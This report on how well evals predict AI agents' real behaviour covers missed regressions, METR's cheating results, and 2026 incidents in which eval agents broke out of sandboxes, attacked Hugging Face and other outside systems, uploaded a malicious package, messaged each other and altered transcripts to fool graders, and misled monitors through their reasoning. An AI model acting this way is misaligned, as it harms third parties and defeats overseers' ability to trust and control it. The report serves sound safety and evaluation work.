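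No eval in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The A/B test was a poor substitute. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and these can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of ratings, along with other measures of user preference, so a model could do well in them because it was sycophantic. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evals and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good.

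The Claude faults of 2025 came from the servers that run the models. In the first, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 initially went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A 200-task suite that sent one request per task would have hit the fault about twice, and two extra failures would lower its score by one point, well within the margin of error. An agent that made 20 independent requests per task would hit it at least once in about 15% of tasks. In practice, Anthropic's system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so the fault affected fewer people but more of each affected person's requests.

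On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, this happened to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic writes that its evals didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that it relied too much on noisy evals. The fault in choosing tokens was especially hard to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the fault, so the system engineers inspected could behave differently from the one users had.

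In 2026 the faults were in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and two products that share its software, but not in the API. A company that tested Opus 4.6 through the API that March would have found nothing wrong, even while the same model did worse work inside Claude Code.

Anthropic's evals partly detected the effect of lowering the default effort setting, which controls how long the model thinks. They showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. Anthropic considered this a good trade until users said they disagreed.

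To save money when someone returned to an old session, Anthropic decided to clear the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. The software should have cleared it once, but it did so again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without a record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. An eval that runs without an hour's break would never trigger it. Two unrelated changes, one of them an experiment that ran only inside the company, also made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

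Anthropic tested its limits on reply length in the right product, but with too narrow a suite of evals. It told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in its final response. Weeks of internal testing showed no regressions. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evals, one of which showed a 3% drop. It now runs a broad suite for every change to the prompt and wants more of its staff to use the exact public version.

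The companies responsible published these accounts after users had complained. The accounts can't show how often evals catch regressions, because releases that an eval blocks and regressions that nobody notices rarely get public reports. But they illustrate why a team that uses a provider's model should run its evals on a schedule as well as at each release, since a change to the provider's servers doesn't trigger the team's release evals.

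### Replayed traffic

Building a suite from recorded requests makes it more like real use. The shop could take last week's conversations, restore a copy of its database as it was when each one began, and let the new version of the agent handle them. The harness blocks real payments and emails, and code compares the changes the two versions make. If the old version exchanged one lamp and the new version exchanged two, someone reads the transcripts. The suite then includes real customers' wording and untidy accounts, which simulated data often lacks.

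The recording stops being realistic once the new agent acts differently from the old one. Suppose the old agent asked Dana for her email address and she gave it. If the new agent asks which lamp she means, her recorded reply doesn't answer the question. The team can either stop the replay at the first difference or have a model play Dana from then on, which brings back the errors of simulated customers. The team also can't grade the new agent by whether it matches the old one, because the old one may have been wrong.

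Replays can also leave out the condition that causes a fault. The Claude Code bug appeared only after an hour's pause, so a harness that replayed old sessions without the pauses would have missed it. Recorded traffic contains only the users and access routes that existed at the time. Even if Railway had replayed every conversation with its own assistant, none would have contained a request from Cursor.

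Privacy limits what a company can record and read. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can see users' conversations, especially those users haven't reported as feedback. In 2025, this protected users but kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

### Staged rollout

In a staged rollout, a company gives a new version of an agent to a small share of users, checks the results and then widens the release. Engineers often call the first group a canary group. The company may also set a soak period, a minimum time that the version must run before the next stage. The agent works with real servers, data and users during the rollout, so far fewer mismatches are possible than in a test environment.

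But a small group takes a long time to reveal a rare harm. If the shop sends 1% of its 500 daily tasks to the new version, that version handles five tasks a day. A mistake that happens once in 1,000 tasks would appear about once every 200 days, or about once every 20 days if the new version handled 10% of tasks. Few teams would wait that long, so the first stages mostly catch common failures.

The team also has to measure the right thing. Anthropic was already using canary groups when the 2025 faults got through, and OpenAI's A/B test was in effect a staged rollout that produced a misleading result. A fault can also stay small until something else changes. Anthropic's routing error had been live for 24 days when a change in traffic made it much worse, and a team that monitored only the first days after each release would have stopped checking by then.

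A staged rollout of an agent with write access limits how many customers a bad version can reach, but not how much damage it does to each one. Going back to the old version stops further mistakes, but it doesn't recover money that the new one has already refunded to the wrong person. In its 2026 report, Anthropic promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less intelligent. These measures work better against gradual losses of quality than against a mistake like the PocketOS deletion, where a single request did all the damage.

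### Sampling live runs

A company can also keep checking the agent after its release by grading a random sample of live runs. This covers the agent as customers use it, including any unannounced changes by its provider. But a live run has no expected end state, so a person or a model has to judge each one from the transcript and the records.

Sampling works well for common faults and poorly for rare ones. Suppose the shop's agent makes a serious mistake in one task in 1,000, or about once every two days. If someone reviews 50 of the 500 daily tasks, they will find one of these mistakes about every 20 days, after roughly ten have happened. For refunds, the shop can do better by having code check each one against its order.

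After the 2025 faults, Anthropic decided to run evals continuously on its production systems. The eval tasks have known answers, unlike sampled conversations, and they run on the same servers as customers' requests. The shop could do something similar with a test account in its live store, though the agent would make real changes that someone would have to reverse.

A platform such as Railway has to monitor its API as well as its own agent, because other companies' agents can reach the API by any route. It could search its logs for tokens that can control a whole account but have been used only for small tasks. If PocketOS used its token only to manage domains, as Crane's account suggests, this search could have found the token before the agent did.

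## Agents that exploit or recognise tests, and tests that reach real systems

The fifth premise is that the agent acts the same in a test as in real use. Suppose every customer in the shop's test database has an email address ending in "example.com" and ordered on the same day. The support agent might notice this and write in its reasoning that the conversation looks like a test. If it then confirms every customer's identity during the test, but skips the check when a real customer is in a hurry, the suite will pass an agent that gives refunds without confirming who is asking.

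### Exploiting a test, recognising it and reacting to it

An agent can exploit a test by scoring without doing the task. It can also recognise that it is being tested, and it can behave differently because of that. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, though people often discuss them together.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent exploited the test | A transcript or end state showing that it passed, or tried to pass, without doing the task | Whether it could have done the task honestly |
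| The agent recognised the test | Its written reasoning, its answers to questions, or signs in the model's internal activity | Whether this affected what it did |
| The agent behaved differently because it recognised the test | Matched trials that differ only in how much they look like a test | Whether the difference is as large in real use |

An agent can exploit a test without recognising that it is being tested. A coding agent that weakens a project's tests until they pass may do the same to a customer's project. An agent can also say that it is probably being tested and then act as it would have otherwise.

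Suppose the support agent mentions a test in 40 of 200 trials and confirms the customer's identity in all 40. In the other 160 trials it skips the check ten times. The agent seems to behave better when it suspects a test, but the artificial customers that prompt its suspicion may also come with the simplest tasks. The difference could also be chance: if the agent skipped the check at the same rate of 10 in 160 whether or not it mentioned a test, 40 trials without a skip would still happen about 8% of the time. To find out whether artificial customers change the agent's behaviour, the team should randomly assign a realistic or an artificial customer to each of the same tasks and compare how often the agent skips the check. The agent may also have recognised tests it didn't mention, because models don't write down everything that influences them.

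### METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the results depended mostly on how it scored cheating. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test suite had over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

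METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task forbids. METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR scored cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
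|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The figure moves so far because the horizon is the point where the success rate falls to 50%, and only the longest tasks show where that is. Here is an invented example with ten trials at each of three task lengths:

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating attempts | Success rate if cheating fails | If left out | If cheating passes |
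|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 88% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 2 | 4 | 40% | 67% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls to 50% on tasks of roughly 10 hours. Under either of the other rules, it is still above 50% on 16-hour tasks, so the horizon is longer than the longest task. The estimate then depends on how the team extends the curve, and a slightly flatter curve can add hundreds of hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts also removes data where the suite has the least, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it left METR with none on several informative long tasks.

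None of these rules shows what the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. For a release gate, a cheating attempt should fail because the agent didn't do the task, and the team should report the number of cheating attempts separately. The standard rule of counting cheating as failure is more worrying when the goal is to find out how dangerous a model could be, because it can underestimate what the model is able to do.

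All three figures also depend on detection, because a cheating attempt that goes unnoticed counts as a success whichever rule the team chooses. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often the model cheats.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR writes that this requirement didn't change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

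METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. But METR might become more concerned if future models cheated much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, a company that sees fewer cheating attempts after an update can't tell from that alone whether its agent is cheating less or hiding it better. It can reduce this uncertainty by planting known exploits in a sample of transcripts and measuring how many its graders catch.

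### Experiments with realism and permission

Experiments that change what an agent sees can show whether its beliefs about a test affect its actions. Anthropic reported experiments of this kind in September 2026, after Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity evals. In each eval, the model had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

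Claude Opus 4.7 found and attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Anthropic's researchers changed one piece of evidence in the transcript and reran the model from that point.

| Change to the evidence | Reruns in which the model acted on the company's system | Reruns in which it did more than read |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 67% | 17% |
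| A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted | 23% | 2% |
| A forceful note in the instructions prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Making the company look more real had no clear effect, because Opus 4.7 already treated it as real. It called the company real in 89% of its answers to follow-up questions, and claimed to have permission in 75%. When the researchers asked who had given that permission, it always admitted it had none. Its actions seemed to depend on whether it thought it had permission, and a test of whether it could tell a simulation from reality would have missed this.

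Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, but that belief may not fully explain the upload. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown each tool result on its own, were much more likely to take it as a sign of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had reasoned its way to whatever let it continue, which would mean it called the environment fake partly because it was going to act.

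Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This is more direct evidence that the model reacts to being watched, but it concerns what the model said about its actions rather than what it did.

These findings changed Anthropic's view of the incidents. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, and reported that Mythos 5 believed the registry was part of the simulation. In September, the company wrote that it shouldn't have based such strong claims on the model's own statements.

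Anthropic also recreated the situation in a simulation, with a task that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model wrote that at least part of the situation was fake. This time it was right, so the experiment can't show what the model would do if it thought the situation was real. The rates are probably also higher than a fixed test would give, because another model was trying to draw out bad behaviour.

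These results suggest that an agent can also behave worse when it thinks someone is testing it, and not only better, as people usually worry, because it treats the harm as imaginary. A company could then reject an agent that would have been careful with real customers. But the company shouldn't assume that the agent would recognise real customers as real, since Mythos 5 called the real internet fake.

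A model may also behave differently in tests and in production for reasons unrelated to recognising the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports an eval of how readily a model compromises infrastructure. This tendency can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with the harness and system prompt of the production version of ChatGPT. The difference came from changing the software and instructions around the model, so it bears on the fourth premise as much as the fifth.

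### Evals that reached outside systems

Test environments are supposed to make an agent's mistakes harmless by isolating the agent from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each discovered that this isolation had failed in some of their cybersecurity evals. All three had turned off safeguards that the models' public versions normally have, to measure what the models could do without them.

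| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face | Six runs at first count, and a seventh found later | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way around the block | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Discovery | A security alert on 19 July | A review of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | A security alert on 28 July |
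| Known consequences | Agents took control of servers and obtained some private data | Agents broke into the systems of three organisations at first count, and a fourth incident came to light later | No evidence of real-world harm |

These cases don't show how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use. Anthropic believes it is unlikely when nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and UK AISI has seen no clear sign of it outside testing. But there are other cases of the same broad kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

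#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its evals in sandboxes without direct internet access, but the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and could itself reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in this service, got online and used the service to leave each other messages. They then attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for ways to cheat on the eval.

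*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although their trials were supposed to be separate. Once agents share discoveries, a team can't treat their results as independent evidence, even if every sandbox started clean.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents messaging each other and using forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to an outage in early July didn't know how significant this was. They rebuilt the service and restarted the evals, and agents were back online by 8 July. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it hadn't turned them on for these evals. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke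 into Hugging Face.

The difficulty of the tasks contributed to the attack. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the answer to their task but believed, based on public documents about the benchmark, that the grader would check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

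The agents also tried to alter the record of what they had done. Wijk and colleagues found small inaccuracies of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The agents said they meant to mislead the automatic grader, not people, but the inaccuracies would also mislead an investigator reading the transcript. This is another reason to grade from records that the agent can't change.

OpenAI has since been strengthening the isolation of its sandboxes and restricting internet access. It also requires monitoring of models' reasoning in every eval that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

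#### Anthropic's four incidents

In Anthropic's case, a misunderstanding with an outside partner, Irregular, left the test environments it had built connected to the internet, so no agent had to break out. In the PyPI case, the package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the activity.

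Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic reports that a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to stop the task, but an error in the harness prevented the stop command from working. It tried to stop seven more times, and between those attempts it broke into a third party's machine.

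Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic paused external cyber evals of unreleased models, then resumed them with new rules for the organisations that run them. By default, the environment can connect only to the model. Evaluators must verify this before each evaluation, confirm that every task has a solution, and use a live monitor that stops the run if the agent goes out of scope. Prompts must tell the agent what it is allowed to do ("You should not access the internet"), because a description such as "You do not have internet access" may be false.

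#### UK AISI's 122 runs

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a different kind of failure, in which agents reached real systems without escaping their sandboxes. UK AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a real attacker could. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

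Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% figure isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this in a fresh run, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier agents had left online. Resetting the sandbox between trials doesn't remove these from other people's websites.

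The activity began on 25 July, and UK AISI found it three days later through general security monitoring. Staff stopped all runs within an hour. UK AISI is still unsure how far the agents believed they were in a fictional exercise. It now requires a reason for granting internet access, and it is introducing finer network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable.

### Unsolvable tasks and limits on the agent

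Broken tasks may have made agents more dangerous in these incidents, in addition to the accuracy problems they seem to cause in public benchmarks, since OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all connect impossible or nearly impossible tasks with agents' attempts to go beyond what they were allowed to do. In some of UK AISI's runs, agents misbehaved when the prompt wrongly implied that the task had no solution within its scope, but they also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

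The problem also occurs outside hacking exercises. Anthropic gave models ordinary software and data tasks that they could finish only by probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to get out in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

A suite still needs tasks that the agent should decline, such as Dana's exchange when there are no white lamps left. But the test author should make these tasks impossible on purpose and give the agent a working way to stop. The agent should be unable to reach real customers, couriers or payment systems from the test environment.

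Clear limits in the prompt also help, as the reruns with Opus 4.7 showed, but the live agent then needs the same limits in its prompt. If the shop doesn't want that, it can leave the limits out of the prompt and enforce them through the test network.

Monitors also need testing. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after a run, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about half. But the same monitor caught the incident involving Anthropic's internal research model largely because that model had written about the harm it was causing. A team might therefore run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version flags anything.

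Anthropic's audits before release hadn't shown that its models might behave this badly. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within its scope. Its tests now include one, though it expects other gaps remain.

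## Decisions that a passing suite can support

No eval suite fully establishes all five premises, but companies still have to decide what their agents may do. Eval builders would make an agent's release depend on passing the suite. Measurement researchers would trust a score only for claims that somebody has shown it supports. Some engineers would rely instead on software that blocks or reverses dangerous actions, whatever the score.

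### The case for evals as the release gate

Anthropic's engineers argue for evals mainly by describing teams that lack them. When users complain that the agent feels worse after a change, such a team can only guess whether they are right. It reproduces each fault by hand, fixes it and hopes that the fix broke nothing else, so customers are the first to find every mistake. Anthropic writes that when a better model comes out, a team without evals faces weeks of testing, while a competitor with evals can upgrade in days.

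Writing the tasks also makes a team decide what the agent should do. Two engineers might read the shop's exchange policy and disagree about whether the 30 days include the day of delivery. They have to settle this before they can write down the expected end state.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers some evidence that evals make live agents safer. OpenAI had given some of its staff a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in ways that the company's pre-deployment evals hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evals, and found that improving the model on those evals led to safer behaviour in production. It also added monitoring and gave users more control before restoring access, so it is hard to isolate what the evals contributed.

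Eval builders don't claim that a pass is sufficient on its own. Anthropic calls automated evals the first line of defence against quality problems, and expects monitoring, user feedback and transcript review to catch some of the problems they miss. That claim is much weaker, and easier to defend, than the one Railway's chief executive made about the PocketOS deletion.

### The case for validating each claim

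El Filali and Bedar describe an evaluation pipeline as an instrument. The task wording, tool format and starting files all affect the result before the agent acts. A team therefore has to show what its pipeline measures before it can use the results.

They also separate evaluation from risk assessment. In a risk assessment, an organisation works out which harms could happen, how severe and likely they are, and what it will accept. An evaluation then tests how often those failures occur. If the shop has never decided how many wrong refunds it can tolerate, a score of 97% can't show whether its agent is good enough.

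Different claims based on the same score need different evidence. The claim that the agent completed 97% of these exchanges needs little more than a sound grader, but the claim that it can exchange items without supervision needs all five premises. In a related comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is drafting guidance on evals, researchers at Princeton called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" as an evaluation objective and urged NIST to cover reliability too.

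This standard is right about what a score proves, but it doesn't cover what the shop should do while the evidence is incomplete. If the shop waits, its staff or an older agent will keep handling exchanges, probably with an unmeasured error rate. El Filali and Bedar don't recommend waiting, and want eval results to determine releases, rollbacks and autonomy, provided that auditors can check the tasks, thresholds and grading rules. They disagree with eval builders mostly about how much a team has to prove before it relies on a pass.

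### The case for enforcement

Gasperowicz (2026), in *Pretty please won't stop your agent from deleting production. Here's what will*, responds to Railway's "We have evals for this". He considers the remark honest but thinks evals are the wrong tool for preventing catastrophes. Evals measure how an agent behaves in tested situations, and the failures that destroy databases tend to come from unusual combinations nobody tested.

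Gasperowicz supports this with arithmetic. Suppose ten engineers each run an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day, and each call has a one-in-a-million chance of being destructive. Over 250 working days, the agents make 2.5 million calls, and the team should expect two or three to be destructive. The chance of a year without any is about 8%. He concludes that the only acceptable rate is zero, and that a company can reach it only by making the action impossible.

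The arithmetic is sound up to that point, but the chance that no such call hits something like a production database is larger than the chance of no such call at all. He writes that it is smaller, but some of the calls would delete things that nobody needs. The rate also matters more than he allows, because at one in a billion the same team would wait 400 years on average for a destructive call. His stronger point is that a team can't easily tell those two rates apart by testing.

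Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, blames the tools that agents use. Many database tools warn before they destroy data, but the warning often includes the option that bypasses it, such as `--force`. An agent trying to finish its task may use that option. Madden cites a case in which a request for one new field ended with 87 dropped tables.

Both authors' companies sell the kind of remedy they recommend. Gasperowicz's makes Monk, which stands between agents and cloud systems, and Madden's makes the database tool Prisma. Crane, who sells car rental software, came to the same view after losing PocketOS's database. He wants enforcement in the API, the tokens and the code that handles deletions, but he was a customer in a dispute with his suppliers and had reason to put the responsibility there. Panayotov's advice to enforce strict rules in ordinary code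 came from an argument about what evals can measure.

OpenAI's view is useful evidence because the company bears the burden of such controls itself. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) argues for training frontier models without live internet access and acknowledges that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases. But it also warns against relying on isolation alone, and the company still evaluates its models at every stage.

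Gasperowicz also recommends evals for behaviour where an occasional lapse is tolerable, such as code style or the choice of tools. His claim covers only irreversible changes on real systems.

### Controls that prevent or reverse damage

Four kinds of control come up repeatedly in these proposals. Each leaves some harm possible, as these examples for the shop's support agent show.

| Control | In the shop | Harm that is still possible |
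|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | The agent's key allows refunds up to $50 and no deletions | A $45 refund to the wrong customer |
| Staged changes | The agent proposes a price change, and someone else puts it into effect | A careless approval |
| Delayed deletion | A deleted order is hidden for 48 hours before the system erases it | A deletion that nobody notices in time |
| Check before each write | Code confirms that the order belongs to the customer | A mistake that the check doesn't cover |

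Limited permissions work best when the agent can't reach a more powerful credential. In Monk, the agent never holds the cloud credentials. It sends a request to a separate program, which checks the permissions of the developer running the agent. The same program writes any confirmation message, because an agent might describe deleting a database as cleaning up an unused connection. Gasperowicz concedes that a customer can weaken this protection by connecting another tool directly to the cloud.

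With staged changes, the system holds an agent's proposed changes until a person, an approval process or an automatic check commits them (TianPan.co, 2026, a personal blog). Prisma plans a service that will try a database change on a copy of the production database, then take a backup just before making the real change.

Delaying deletion leaves time to reverse a mistake, as Railway's 48-hour delay now does. The delay works only if the agent can't shorten it or erase the copies needed to restore the data.

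In Prisma's new version, a migration (a set of commands that changes a database's structure) records which version of the database it starts from and won't run on any other. This would stop many migrations that an agent sends to the wrong database, but not if that database is at the same version as the intended one. Each step also checks beforehand that the database is in the expected condition, and afterwards that the change worked.

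A simpler check prevents some double charges. TianPan.co recommends giving every write an identifier derived from the run and the step. If the software resends a charge after a dropped connection, the payment system recognises the identifier and ignores the repeat. But if the agent decides to charge the customer again in a later step, that request gets a new identifier and goes through.

### SABER's check before each write

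Besides auditing τ-bench, *SABER*, a paper by Amazon researchers, tests a safeguard that concentrates on writes. It first compares agents' runs with successful reference runs and counts the extra and missing writes and reads in each. It then estimates how each extra or missing call affected the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

Each extra or missing write cut the odds of completing a task by between 55% and 96%, depending on the model and the tasks. Each extra or missing read cut them by between 1% and 19%. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 has a 75% chance of completing an airline task, which is odds of 3 to 1. By the study's estimates, one extra write would reduce that chance to about 11%, while one extra read would reduce it to about 71%.

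Part of this difference comes from τ-bench's full-state comparison, which usually fails a trial with an extra write but isn't affected by an extra read. The researchers also counted calls without checking their contents, so an agent that makes the right number of refunds to the wrong customers shows no deviation.

The safeguard has three parts. Before each write, a second model restates the proposed action in plain language and asks the user to confirm it. The second model also reminds the agent of the relevant rules, and it summarises the earlier conversation so that old confirmations don't clutter the agent's context. On the corrected τ-bench tasks, the results were:

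| Model | Airline, without | Airline, with | Retail, without | Retail, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Thinking 235B | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

Only Qwen's gains are clearly too large to be chance, given three runs of 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. The models are also from 2025, and the weakest had the most room to improve.

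A separate test with Qwen measured the reminder and the confirmation individually and together. On the airline tasks, the score rose from 58.0% to 68.0% with the reminder alone, 68.7% with confirmation alone, and 78.7% with both. On the retail tasks, the score was above 80% with either one alone but only 77.7% with both. The reminder alone helped about as much as confirmation alone, and it requires no input from the user.

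These results help explain why an instruction to ask before writing lowered goal completion in SABENCH, where no simulated user could answer. In SABER the simulated user could answer, and completion mostly rose. But that user had a clear goal and could reject every wrong action, while a real customer might agree without reading the request.

SABER measures completed tasks, not prevented harm. Its safeguard also doesn't strictly enforce anything, since it relies on the second model to recognise that an action is a write. After the user replies, the agent's next action runs without another check. If Dana rejects an exchange, the agent could make a different mistake on its second attempt, and the safeguard wouldn't stop it.

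### What controls can't replace

Controls need testing too, as the failure of Cursor's Plan Mode showed. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models continuously try to break out of its isolated training systems. For a simpler test, the shop could use its agent's real credentials on a copy of its systems and try every forbidden action by every available route. It should also delete some records and restore them.

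Evals of the agent often leave these controls out. An unrelated benchmark of coding agents, also called *SABER*, runs them in containers that don't fully reproduce cloud permissions, shared accounts or company policies. An agent could do well on this benchmark even if the company had misconfigured the agent's production permissions.

Controls also can't prevent harm that the rules allow, such as a small refund to the wrong customer or a false statement about the returns policy. Monk gives an agent the same permissions as the developer running it, so if that developer can delete a production database, the remaining protection is a confirmation step.

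Confirmations take up people's time and attention. In SABER's data, about one step in six was a write. At that rate, if the shop's agent handles 500 tasks a day with 20 steps each, staff would have to confirm more than 1,600 writes. At 30 seconds each, that would take nearly 14 hours a day. Gasperowicz argues that people who see many such requests start approving everything. The shop would do better to save confirmations for the few writes it can't undo.

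### An expected-loss calculation

A company can compare evals and undo periods by estimating how much each would reduce its losses. The expected yearly loss from destructive calls is

L = N × p × [u × a + (1 − u) × b]

*N* is the number of tool calls a year, *p* is the chance that a call destroys a database the company needs, and *u* is the chance that the company can undo the damage. A deletion costs *a* if the company can undo it and *b* if it can't.

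Take Gasperowicz's team, with 2.5 million calls a year and a one-in-a-million chance per call that the agent deletes such a database. Assume that a permanent deletion costs $200,000 in rebuilding work and lost business, that a successful undo costs $2,000 in staff time and downtime, and that the undo works 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, nobody notices the deletion soon enough or the restore fails.

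Without an undo period, the expected loss is 2.5 × $200,000, or $500,000 a year. With an undo period, the average deletion costs 0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $200,000, or $11,900, so the expected loss falls to 2.5 × $11,900, or $29,750 a year. The table shows how both yearly figures change with p.

| Chance per call | Expected deletions a year | Loss without an undo period | Loss with an undo period |
|---|---|---|---|
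| 1 in 100,000 | 25 | $5,000,000 | $297,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.5 | $500,000 | $29,750 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.25 | $50,000 | $2,975 |

To match that reduction by improving the agent, the team would have to make deletions about 17 times rarer. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* trained models to check each planned action for safety before taking it, and reports cutting harmful actions by up to half. If training halved the deletion rate here, it would save $250,000 a year, while the undo period would save about $470,000.

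The undo period is also much easier to verify. By the rule of three, the team would need about 50 million clean calls to show that deletions had become 17 times rarer. It would need only about 60 successful practice restores to show that the undo works at least 95% of the time. Those restores would have to cover varied cases, because repeating one easy case 60 times would show little about the others.

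But the rate still matters. If it is ten times higher than the team assumed, the yearly loss rises to nearly $300,000 even with an undo period. An eval suite can't confirm a rate of one in a million, but it can reveal an agent that deletes things once in 1,000 calls, and no company should put such an agent on live systems. Evals can also make the remaining failures rarer, which reduces losses with or without an undo period.

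The result depends heavily on u, because most of the $11,900 comes from the 5% of deletions that the company can't reverse. If the agent's credential can also erase the backups, u could be close to zero, and $11,900 would be far too low. A 48-hour delay also works better for a missing database, which people notice quickly, than for a wrongly changed address that nobody looks at for a month.

Expected loss is an average, so it can understate the danger to a small company. With one destructive call in ten million and no undo period, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, but there is about a 22% chance of losing at least $200,000 that year, which could bankrupt some companies.

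### Evidence for four decisions

How much a pass should count for depends on what a mistake would cost and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Decision | What the suite has to show | What else the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two versions | A difference larger than chance, on a suite that can detect such differences | A quick way back to the old version |
| Release a read-only agent | Accurate answers, and no data that the user has no right to see | Credentials that can't write |
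| Allow reversible writes | Few wrong or unrequested changes, judged by the full end state | A tested undo, and a way to notice mistakes in time |
| Allow irreversible writes | A rate of harm low enough for the size of the harm | A limit on each action, or separate approval |

#### Comparing two versions

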